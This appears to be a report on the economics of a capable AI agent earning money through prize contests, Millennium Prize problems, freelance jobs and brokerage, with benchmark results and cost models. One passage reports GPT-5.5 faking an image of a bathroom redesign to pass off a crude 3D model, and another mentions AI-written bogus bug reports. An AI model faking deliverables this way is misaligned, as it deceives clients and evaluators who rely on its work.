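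The $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, has a similar condition. It includes $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, but with models they had not released.

These conditions would hinder a capable agent less than they seem to, because its owner doesn't have to enter the agent itself. The agent could write a small program that fits the limits, as Nvidia's engineers did, and the owner could publish that program while keeping the agent private. If the entry has to be a new model, training it might cost more than the prize.

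Payment is also slow. A typical Kaggle contest runs for about three months, and the winners must then hand over their code and pass identity and tax checks. A bug bounty can pay within weeks, but usually only to the first person who reports a flaw.

### The Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems it chose in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents proved that the speed of an idealised fluid can become infinite, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof and its translation together took less than four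 and a half days.

Getting paid for solving a Millennium Prize problem would take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires the solver to publish the solution in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, rather than submit it directly to the institute, and then wait at least two years while other mathematicians examine it. If they generally accept it, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, which reports "within a reasonable time". A winner receives the money within 90 days of hearing the decision. The institute can also award nothing, without explaining why.

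Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have considered it for a prize before September 2028. The only precedent took longer. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his award in 2010. (He turned it down.)

OpenAI won't collect the money either. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes its statement: "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result." The rules don't include a way to claim the prize, since the institute monitors the mathematical literature itself. The two-year waiting period would start when a journal published the proof.

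The institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, which follows the institute's listing as of 23 November, gives the problem's official status as "Active" and calls OpenAI's result a proposed solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed in October that the proof in Lean is not the one in OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch could matter quite a lot for the prize, because the institute won't consider supplementary material from an author, so a correct Lean file might not make up for a mistake in the published paper.

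It is also unclear who should get the money. OpenAI's proof relies heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed over several years. They built solutions out of infinitely many layers and showed that the result could blow up. The remaining step was to do this with an outside force on the fluid that was smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. Under Clay's rules, the institute gives special attention to earlier insights on which a solution crucially depends, and it may include the people behind them in the award. An equal three-way split would leave OpenAI with about $333,000.

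The project would have lost money even if the prize had been paid immediately. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The model wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text, each a little shorter than a word), according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The $1 million prize would cover that only if a million tokens cost less than about $7.70. Failed attempts would add to the cost. OpenAI had the model try all six open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI presumably got publicity worth far more than $1 million, but most entrants couldn't count on that.

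Checking a proof faster doesn't necessarily speed up payment. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and specialists certified it the next day. But no person has read all of it, and a journal would have to find referees who could. Under its rules, the institute can relax its conditions on journals if experts think a solution is likely to be correct, but the two-year wait would still apply. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

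The institute pays only for complete solutions. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of half of a third problem, on the mathematics of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five outside physicists accepted it in November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But half a solution earns nothing, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that the other half is "pretty far off". If the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results hold up, a capable agent arriving now would find four prizes left, worth $4 million in total, and could win each only once.

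### What AI systems have won

AI systems have won larger sums in a contest designed for them. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. They had spent two years building their systems, so the prizes reflect the engineers' skill at least as much as what the systems could do alone.

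In 2025, an AI system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. This is good evidence that AI can compete with skilled people at finding flaws, but much weaker evidence about income, because the leaderboard counts reputation points rather than dollars and XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them.

Forecasting tournaments pay very little. Entrants on the website Metaculus give probabilities for future events and, unlike traders on a prediction market, don't stake any money. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the site's summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, and an AI won a season of the cup in 2026. But the leading entrants in the summer 2025 season shared a prize pool of only $5,000. An AI with the same skill would earn more on a prediction market if its forecasts were good enough to beat the market's prices after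 fees, which is harder than beating other forecasters.

### How sponsors respond

Sponsors have to read submissions, and AI has made these very easy to produce. Curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, had paid out roughly $100,000 in bug bounties since 2019 when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, closed the programme at the end of January 2026. Stenberg reported that the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in plausible nonsense written by AI. A capable agent's reports would be correct, but a volunteer can't know that without reading them, and closing the bounty excluded good reporters as well as bad ones.

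Correct reports can overwhelm a sponsor too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions in March 2026. HackerOne, which runs it, explained that AI was helping researchers find flaws faster than open-source developers could fix them. Some contest organisers restrict AI instead. AtCoder bars most uses of generative AI in its regular algorithm contests, though it allowed Sakana's agent to enter the contest that the agent won.

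A capable agent could therefore earn much less from bounties in its second year than in its first, even if the rules do not change. Suppose a company's software contains 100 flaws that the agent can find, its developers add 20 more each year, and the company pays $2,000 for each. The agent earns $200,000 in the first year by clearing the backlog and $40,000 in the second. If the company then halves its payments because flaws have become easy to find, second-year earnings fall to $20,000, and five equally capable agents sharing that total could each expect $4,000.

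Sponsors keep bringing new problems, so contests don't have a backlog in the same way. But a sponsor offers $50,000 because it doesn't know who can solve its problem. Once it can rent a capable agent and get the answer for $1,300 of computing, it has little reason to hold a contest.

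## Paid work by the job

A company that stops holding contests can hire the agent directly. The two sides usually agree on a price before the work starts, so the agent doesn't lose its fee to a slightly better rival. The client pays only if it accepts the work.

### What one job earns

For one copy of the agent,

> net earnings = jobs attempted × (acceptance rate × price after fees − computing − checking)

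The acceptance rate is the share of attempted jobs that clients accept and pay for. Suppose a client offers $200 for a sales dashboard, and the website that connects the two sides keeps 10%, which leaves $180. The agent uses $30 of computing, and its owner pays someone $20 to check the result before it goes out. If the agent attempts 100 of these jobs a month, its net earnings depend on the acceptance rate as follows:

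| Acceptance rate | Revenue after fees | Costs | Net earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $16,200 | $5,000 | $11,200 |
| 50% | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 25% | $4,500 | $5,000 | −$500 |
| 15% | $2,700 | $5,000 | −$2,300 |

The agent breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 28%. The owner has already spent the money by the time the client says no, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't reduce costs.

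Some clients let the agent try again after a rejection. If a second try costs another $50, it is worth making only when its chance of success is above 28%. An agent that succeeds half the time on every try raises its average profit from $40 to $60 a job by retrying once. If it succeeds only a quarter of the time, retrying increases its average loss from $5 to $8.75. Rejections also lead to bad reviews, which make later jobs harder to win.

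An agent that works fast should look for fixed-price contracts. If it finishes a ten-hour job in ten minutes and honestly bills $60 an hour, it receives $10. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work. Clients paid a fixed price in 61% of them and by the hour in the rest.

The first payment can arrive within a few weeks. On a fixed-price job, Upwork gives the client up to 14 days to review the work, then holds the money for another five. Winning that first job without any reviews may take longer. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais hired inexperienced data-entry workers at random on oDesk, now part of Upwork. She found that a short job with a detailed public review improved their later employment and earnings. A new agent might therefore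 benefit from taking its first few jobs at a very low price.

### Tests built from freelance jobs

In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a test made from 1,488 programming jobs that the software company Expensify had posted on Upwork. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature and were worth $1 million in total. For some jobs, the model had to write code, which was checked by automated tests. For others, it had to choose the best of several proposals from freelancers. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned about $400,000. It solved 26% of the coding jobs in the public part of the test.

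A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81% on the coding jobs. OpenAI had revised the test since the earlier score, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Expensify's code is also public, so later models' training data may have included the real fixes. None of the models earned money, because human freelancers had already done the work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. The researchers started with Upwork's 64 categories and excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking) and projects that require talking to people, because these didn't suit a standard test. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The final set has 240 projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements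 and data analysis.

Each project comes with the original brief, the input files, the professional's finished work and the professional's report of what it cost and how long it took. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The mean cost was $632.60 and the mean time was 28.9 hours. That is about $22 an hour, far less than the best professionals charge. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

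At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best score rose about sixfold in less than a year, but only partly because the models improved. The testers also gave the agents professional software and more computing power, and added an agent that criticised each result until the working agent had fixed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so today's best score is probably higher.

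The center capped the computing budget at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. Those caps allow a rough calculation of what the agents would have earned if someone had paid them:

| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per project | Budget cap | Net earnings if the agent spends the whole budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 | −$10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | $3 |
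| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | −$50 |

The revenue column assumes that each agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects. Actual spending was often below the cap, and Fable 5 would break even at about $100 a project, but the table leaves out fees and the cost of checking the work. On these numbers, today's agents are near break-even if they take every job, and the most capable one isn't clearly the most profitable.

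An agent could do far better by turning down the jobs it will fail. If Fable 5 took only the projects it could complete, it would make about $480 on each, even after spending its whole budget. But current agents are poor judges of this kind of work. The center built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, yet it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that humans accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the actual 3D model to see that it was a crude, untextured shape.

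A capable agent would succeed on nearly every project. At $480 a job and one job a day, a single copy would net about $175,000 a year if it always had another client waiting.

Partly successful work is worth much less to a client than its score may suggest. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher tried to hand three work tasks to agents in February 2026, and they failed all three. One agent wrote an article with so many small errors that, after two rounds of comments, the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. By October, the best models were scoring 65% on average on a broader set of Epoch's tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), but a client wouldn't necessarily pay for 65% of the work. The following month, Hong tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the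 standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Agents that clients have paid

When the start-up Cognition introduced its programming agent Devin in March 2024, it said that Devin could do real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork and released a video of it working on one. The programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the job advertisement and found that the client had asked for instructions on running an image-recognition model on a rented server. Devin did something else, which included fixing errors in code it had written. The video didn't show a client accepting or paying for any work.

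Customer service provides better evidence, because companies do pay agents by the job there. In 2023, the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents each time its agent, Fin, resolved a customer's question. If Fin had to pass the question to a person, Intercom charged nothing, so it bore the cost of failure as a freelancer does. Intercom's test of success is fairly lenient, since a conversation can count as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom also already had clients and a sales team, which an agent starting alone would not have.

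Agents have also tried to hire people on Upwork. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that clients' agents were advertising jobs they couldn't finish themselves, so far without much success. A capable agent that learned to hire well could take on larger projects and use people for the physical parts.

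### Long jobs

Larger projects pay more, but an agent has more chances to go wrong on them. Estimates of an agent's cost relative to a person's depend heavily on how quickly its reliability falls as jobs get longer. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that results from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each hour of work. At a constant risk, an agent that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person 10 hours would succeed a quarter of the time at 20 hours and a sixteenth at 40.

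Suppose the agent starts again from scratch after each failure. Let T be the job length at which it succeeds half the time, with every length measured in the hours a person would need. Then

> cost per accepted job = hours × agent's cost per hour × 2^(hours / T)

A person's cost is just hours × hourly pay, so the agent is cheaper up to

> break-even length = T × log₂(person's hourly pay / agent's cost per hour)

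The next table assumes that T is 10 hours and that a person earns $100 an hour. Each attempt by the agent costs $5 in computing and $20 in human checking for every hour the job would take a person. The third column follows Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of the METR data, which suggests that the risk of failure falls as a job goes on. It replaces the exponent hours / T with (hours / T)^0.7, where 0.7 is within his range for recent models.

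| Length of job | Agent's cost, constant risk | Agent's cost, falling risk | Person's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | $177 | $192 | $500 |
| 10 hours | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $1,540 | $2,000 |
| 40 hours | $16,000 | $6,230 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | $512,000 | $39,000 | $8,000 |

The agent stops being cheaper at 20 hours if the risk is constant and at about 27 hours if it falls. Free computing would raise the constant-risk figure only from 20 hours to 23, because most of the cost is checking. Doubling T would raise it from 20 hours to 40. That may not take long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts T at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview on its mostly software tasks, up from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet early in 2025.

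The costs at the bottom of the table are so high because the whole job is thrown away after each failure. If the agent can split a 40-hour job into eight 5-hour pieces and have someone check each piece before it continues, the cost falls from $16,000 to about $1,400, assuming a constant risk of failure, plus the cost of fitting the pieces together. Splitting the job works for many programs, but much less well for an argument or a design that has to be coherent as a whole.

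The pattern also probably doesn't hold outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that took people longer. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The cost estimates are therefore most useful for today's agents on long programming jobs. A capable agent would be about as reliable as the best people, who seem to become much less likely to fail once they are well into a job.

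### When copies flood the market

A single copy earning $175,000 a year wouldn't affect prices, but many copies would. Upwork's clients spent about $4 billion through the site in 2024. Fiverr reported 3.6 million active buyers who spent about $300 each, or $1.1 billion in total. If the average job on both sites paid as much as the average project in the Remote Labor Index, about 22,000 copies each doing one job a day could do all the jobs on both sites.

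Upwork (2026) quotes a forecast that the whole market for digital knowledge work will reach $1.3 trillion by 2028, roughly 250 times what clients spend on the two sites. But firms give much of that work to employees and to suppliers they already know, and a new agent can't bid for it on a website.

When more copies push prices down, total spending may rise or fall. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the number of jobs that clients buy is proportional to price^(−ε), so

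> total spending is proportional to price^(1 − ε)

With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price leads clients to buy 41% more jobs, and total spending falls to 71% of its old level. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as many jobs and spending doubles. If competition cut the price of the $1,000 contract translation to its $5 computing cost, spending would fall to 7% of its old level with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, it would rise two-hundredfold, which would require 40,000 times as many translations. Clients don't have that many contracts, so demand can't stay that elastic as the price falls to $5.

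If an owner faces no competing agents and the elasticity is 0.5, the owner should charge slightly less than human translators do, because any further cut loses revenue. If the elasticity is 2 and the cost is $5, the same owner's most profitable price is $10, provided that the elasticity holds over that range. Owners with equally capable rivals make almost no profit in either market, however much total spending grows.

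Upwork's figures show that demand for AI-related work grew, but they don't give its price elasticity. According to Upwork (2026), contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending rose by about 65%. Elastic demand could produce that rise, but new tools had also made clients want more of this work at any price. The change in demand was clearly large, because a lower price can't explain the growth in professional services that use AI. There, the number of contracts grew by 72% while earnings per contract rose by 22%.

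In older kinds of work, clients are buying less. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites counts by the data firm Vollna showing that job postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. It also reports that Upwork's managers blamed AI for weaker demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index. Many of these clients presumably now do the work themselves with a chatbot. An agent seeking small jobs therefore competes with the client's own AI subscription as well as with other freelancers.

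Jobs that involve AI are bigger but pay little more per hour. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the details: fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same line of work, while the hourly rates offered were only 1.5% higher. Hourly AI-related contracts also involved about 41% more hours. The extra money mostly pays for extra work, so a person gains little. An agent that does the extra work for a few dollars of computing would keep most of the larger fixed fee.

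Being highly skilled may also give a worker less of an advantage than it once did. Siddiq and Zhang built a model to predict which workers clients would hire, and measured how much it relied on price and how much on evidence of skill, such as education, past work and reviews. After the release of ChatGPT, the importance of skill fell by about 7.8% in the work most exposed to AI, compared with work that AI doesn't affect. The importance of price rose by about 1.1%, and demand shifted towards cheaper workers. These effects are small but were still growing in early 2026. They are also approximate, because Siddiq and Zhang had only the workers' profiles and rates from March 2026, not the ones clients had seen earlier. The shift is partly good for a new agent, because its lack of a track record matters slightly less and it can easily charge low rates.

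### A simulated job market

No real job market yet consists mainly of competing agents, so Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated one. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's bidding to train a skill. It can see every agent's reputation but not their real skills. The simulated client then scores each bid, with some randomness added:

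> score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / bid)^0.4

An agent with half its rival's reputation must bid about 35% of the rival's price to get the same score, so a newcomer might have to work for very little at first, even if it is better than everyone else.

Eight language models and two simple programs competed over 100 rounds. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B earned the most. It won 93% of its bids and, on the jobs it won, charged about 55% of the client's budget on average. GPT-5 earned only 3% less by charging 74% of the budget and winning 59% of the time. Undercutting competitors was therefore only slightly more profitable than charging more and winning less often.

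When the simulation revealed the winning prices from the previous round, agents undercut one another and bids kept falling. The agents also trained less, since they were competing more on price than on quality. They trained more when pay depended on the quality of the work.

In a separate test with 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues let each agent do many jobs at once. The agents with the best reputations took a larger share of the work because they no longer had to turn jobs away. If every job needed the same skill, a single agent could dominate the market. Splitting the work into 64 skills with separate reputations reduced the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.70 to 0.24. An owner whose agent is the first to enter a field could therefore keep most of the work there for a while, but the agent would have to build a new reputation in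 each new field.

The simulation probably exaggerates the harm from falling prices. It offered the competing models 16 jobs a round however little they charged, so the price elasticity of demand was zero. Real clients would offer more work to agents that cost half as much.

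## Brokerage

A broker finds two parties who would both gain from a deal, gets them to agree on terms, and keeps a share of the price as a commission. A freelancer's fee depends roughly on how long the job would take a person, but a broker's fee grows with the value of the deal:

> yearly income = average deal value × commission × deals closed

A broker who finds the buyer for a $415,000 house and gets a 2.4% commission earns about $10,000 without owning it. Brokerage therefore looks like a very good way to start for a highly skilled AI agent with $350.

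### Freight, homes and companies

Freight brokers find trucks for companies that have goods to move. They quote the company one price, pay the trucker a lower one and keep the difference. C.H. Robinson, the largest American freight broker, reported revenue of about $17.7 billion for 2024 and kept about $2.8 billion of it after paying carriers, a commission of 16%.

Real estate agents earn a smaller percentage of a much higher price. The property site Redfin put the average US buyer's agent commission at 2.43% in the second quarter of 2025, and the seller's agent usually gets a similar amount. Brokers who sell small companies, such as shops and restaurants, commonly charge about 10%. For larger companies, many brokers use some version of the Lehman formula, which is 5% of the first million dollars, 4% of the second, 3% of the third, 2% of the fourth and 1% of the rest. On a $10 million company,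 that comes to $200,000, or 2%.

| Deal | Value | Commission | Fee | Usual time to complete | Deals needed to earn $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truckload of freight | $2,000 | 16% | $320 | 2 to 7 days | 3,125 |
| Home, one side of the sale | $415,000 | 2.4% | $10,000 | 3 months | 100 |
| Small company | $350,000 | 10% | $35,000 | 6 months | 29 |
| Mid-sized company | $10 million | 2% | $200,000 | 9 to 12 months | 5 |

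The home and small-company values are close to recent American medians, while the other two are examples. The times are rough estimates and cover only deals that succeed. Many companies put up for sale never find a buyer, and a broker who works only on commission earns nothing from them.

Freight brokers need capital, even though they don't need to buy what they sell, because customers often take 30 days to pay and truckers want their money sooner. A broker that moves 100 of these loads a week and pays truckers on delivery would have about $720,000 tied up at any time. It could instead sell its unpaid invoices to a finance company and get most of the money within days. If the finance company charged 3%, that would cost the broker $60 of the $320 it makes on each load.

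Brokers spend most of the commission on running the business. C.H. Robinson made a profit of $198 million on revenue of $5.36 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $74 on a $2,000 load, according to RTTNews' *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026). StockStory's *RXO (NYSE:RXO) Delivers Strong Q2 CY2026 Numbers, Stock Soars* (2026) reports that its rival RXO had an operating margin of 0.1% in the second quarter, or $2 on the same load. A capable agent that did the staff's work for a few dollars of computing could keep most of the $320, or charge half as much and take customers from other brokers.

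The upper limit on brokerage earnings is therefore high. C.H. Robinson is making about $800 million a year at its third-quarter pace, and a firm of that size with almost no costs could make close to $3 billion. Commissions on American home sales total even more. About 4 million existing homes are sold each year, so two $10,000 commissions on each sale add up to $80 billion. But the National Association of Realtors has about 1.5 million members, and an equal split would give each of them only $53,000 before expenses.

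### Skills and missing assets

A human broker has time for only a limited number of clients. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents will greatly reduce the cost of searching for deals, communicating and writing contracts. An agent is limited mainly by computing power when it bargains, so it can start early, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. The paper's example is an agent that starts negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026.

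*How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* (FreightWaves, 2026) reports, citing the company's finance chief, that its main trucking division gets about 600,000 requests for quotes a year. Staff used to answer 60% to 65% of them, in 17 to 20 minutes, and an AI agent now answers every request in 32 seconds. If the extra quotes led to deals as often as the others, the division would close about 1.6 times as many deals. The real gain is probably smaller, because staff presumably ignored the least promising requests. C.H. Robinson also says that quotes for air and ocean freight now take two or three minutes instead of one to three days, and it has a pair of agents that can make 100 calls about missed pickups at once. A new agent would therefore be competing with software that is already fast.

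An AI agent might do more for home sellers, because human brokers have a weak incentive to hold out for a good price. At a commission of 2.4%, an extra $10,000 for the seller is worth $240 to the broker. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), compared homes that Chicago-area brokers sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. The brokers' own homes stayed on the market about ten days longer and sold for 3.7% more. On a $415,000 home that is about $15,000, which is more than the whole commission. An AI agent that got this price for every client would earn only about $370 more per sale, so it would profit from its skill mainly by attracting more clients.

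Attracting the first clients is the hard part. A new AI agent has no reputation, and its owner may need a licence or a licensed partner. Many home sellers sign an exclusive contract with one broker, so an agent that finds a buyer can't simply take over the seller's side. Clients want someone they can sue if a shipment disappears or a contract contains an expensive mistake. Freight is probably the easiest of these markets to enter, since a customer risks less on one truckload than on a house. But American freight brokers must still post a $75,000 bond or trust fund.

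### AI agents that buy and sell

The best evidence on AI negotiators comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a budget of $100. Their AI agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without human involvement. In the market whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

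Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and items. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on items with an average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

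The stronger model got better terms, by around 12% or 13% of the average price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) also found that some models negotiate much better than others. Unlike a broken bike, houses and freight usually have a going rate that both sides know, so these percentages might not apply to them.

The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that would often arise by chance. Clients who can't tell that a skilled broker got them a better price won't pay a higher commission for it, at least until the broker has a long public record. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but a 10% commission on the 186 deals would have brought in only about $2 per deal.

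*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents search for a deal as well as how they haggle. It simulated a market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, with an agent acting for each. A customer might want crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. A purchase missing any of these was worth nothing to the customer, and one with all of them was worth twice the average price of the items, minus what the agent paid.

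When the simulation gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest total value possible. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with more results. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 in the largest restaurant market cut the value customers received by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

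Depending on the model and market, the agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. Agents like these would make poor brokers, since comparing many offers is most of the job, but a fast broker could earn a lot by selling to them. A capable agent would wait and compare offers. These were 2025 models, so today's best may already do so.

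### Removing the middleman

If matching becomes cheap, buyers and sellers may not need a broker at all. The most that two parties would pay one is the difference it makes to them:

> largest possible fee = (1 − q) × gain from the deal + search costs saved

Here q is the chance that the buyer and seller would make the same deal on their own. Suppose a machine is worth $100,000 to a buyer and $80,000 to its owner, so a sale creates a gain of $20,000. If a $2,000 search would bring them together 40% of the time, they would pay a broker up to $14,000. If a $50 search by their own AI agents would bring them together 95% of the time, they would pay at most $1,050.

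Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human ones for a related reason. The best human agents can charge a percentage of a large deal because they are scarce and because a big reward makes them try harder. Software is cheap to copy and works without that incentive. An AI agent's fee could still rise with the stakes if more computing produced a better result, but the benefit of extra computing eventually shrinks. They think such agents may be free with advertising, bundled with other products or sold by subscription.

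Brokers do not always lose their commissions when customers can go online. American airlines paid travel agents about 10% of the ticket price until 1995, then capped these commissions and had mostly stopped paying them by 2002, as customers began to book online. Home buyers have been able to search listings online for about as long, yet they still use brokers. In August 2024, a legal settlement began requiring American buyers to agree on their broker's pay in writing. Many people expected commissions to fall, but the average commission for buyers' brokers in Redfin's data rose from 2.38% to 2.43% over the following year. One likely reason for the difference is that a plane ticket is the same whoever sells it, while most people buy a house only a few times and are afraid of getting it wrong.

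Even if commissions do not fall, brokers may not get rich. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (2003), compared American cities in 1980 and 1990. Where house prices were higher, each commission was larger, but more people became brokers, each sold fewer houses, and the typical broker earned no more. Equally capable AI agents could likewise waste their commissions on competing for clients.

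In February 2026, investors suddenly began to worry about freight brokers. Parmar and Sarkar's *C.H. Robinson CEO says AI will drive freight brokerage consolidation* traces the panic to Algorhythm Holdings, which had said its software helped customers increase freight volumes by 300% to 400% without hiring. Algorhythm was formerly a karaoke company, according to Overdrive's *Will AI kill brokerages?* (2026). On 12 February, C.H. Robinson's shares fell 14.5%, Landstar's 15.6% and RXO's 20.5%, according to FreightWaves' *Logistics stock selloff Thursday brings assurances of calm*. C.H. Robinson still closed at more than twice its low of the previous April, after a year in which investors had rewarded it for using AI to cut costs.

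Analysts at the investment bank Baird thought the main cause was that freely available agents might let small brokers automate their office work and catch up with large ones. C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, predicted the opposite, because small firms lack the data that large ones have collected. A capable agent would immediately remove the large firms' advantage in labour, but it would still have to collect the data.

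Brokers' results since then show no sign that customers are leaving, but 2026 was a poor test because a broker's revenue rises with truckload prices, which made their largest jump since 2021 (RXO, 2026). At the trucking company ArcBest, revenue in the division that arranges transport on other firms' vehicles rose by about 25%, but *ArcBest CEO Credits Cost Cuts, Asset-Light Momentum for Profit Surge* (Bagalkote, 2026) reports that daily shipments rose by only 1.2%. Commissions are harder to track. *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (STAT Times, 2026) reports that the company's gross profit per tonne of air freight rose by 28.5% in the third quarter, but that is a dollar amount, and gross profit as a percentage of the air freight price could have fallen if prices rose even faster.

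Some of what brokers sell would keep its value even if finding a match cost nothing. In SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'*, Christopher Kuhn, an analyst at the investment bank Benchmark, said a big corporation was unlikely to replace a major broker with the new software. Such a customer is partly paying the broker to check the truckers and cover the loss if one steals the goods.

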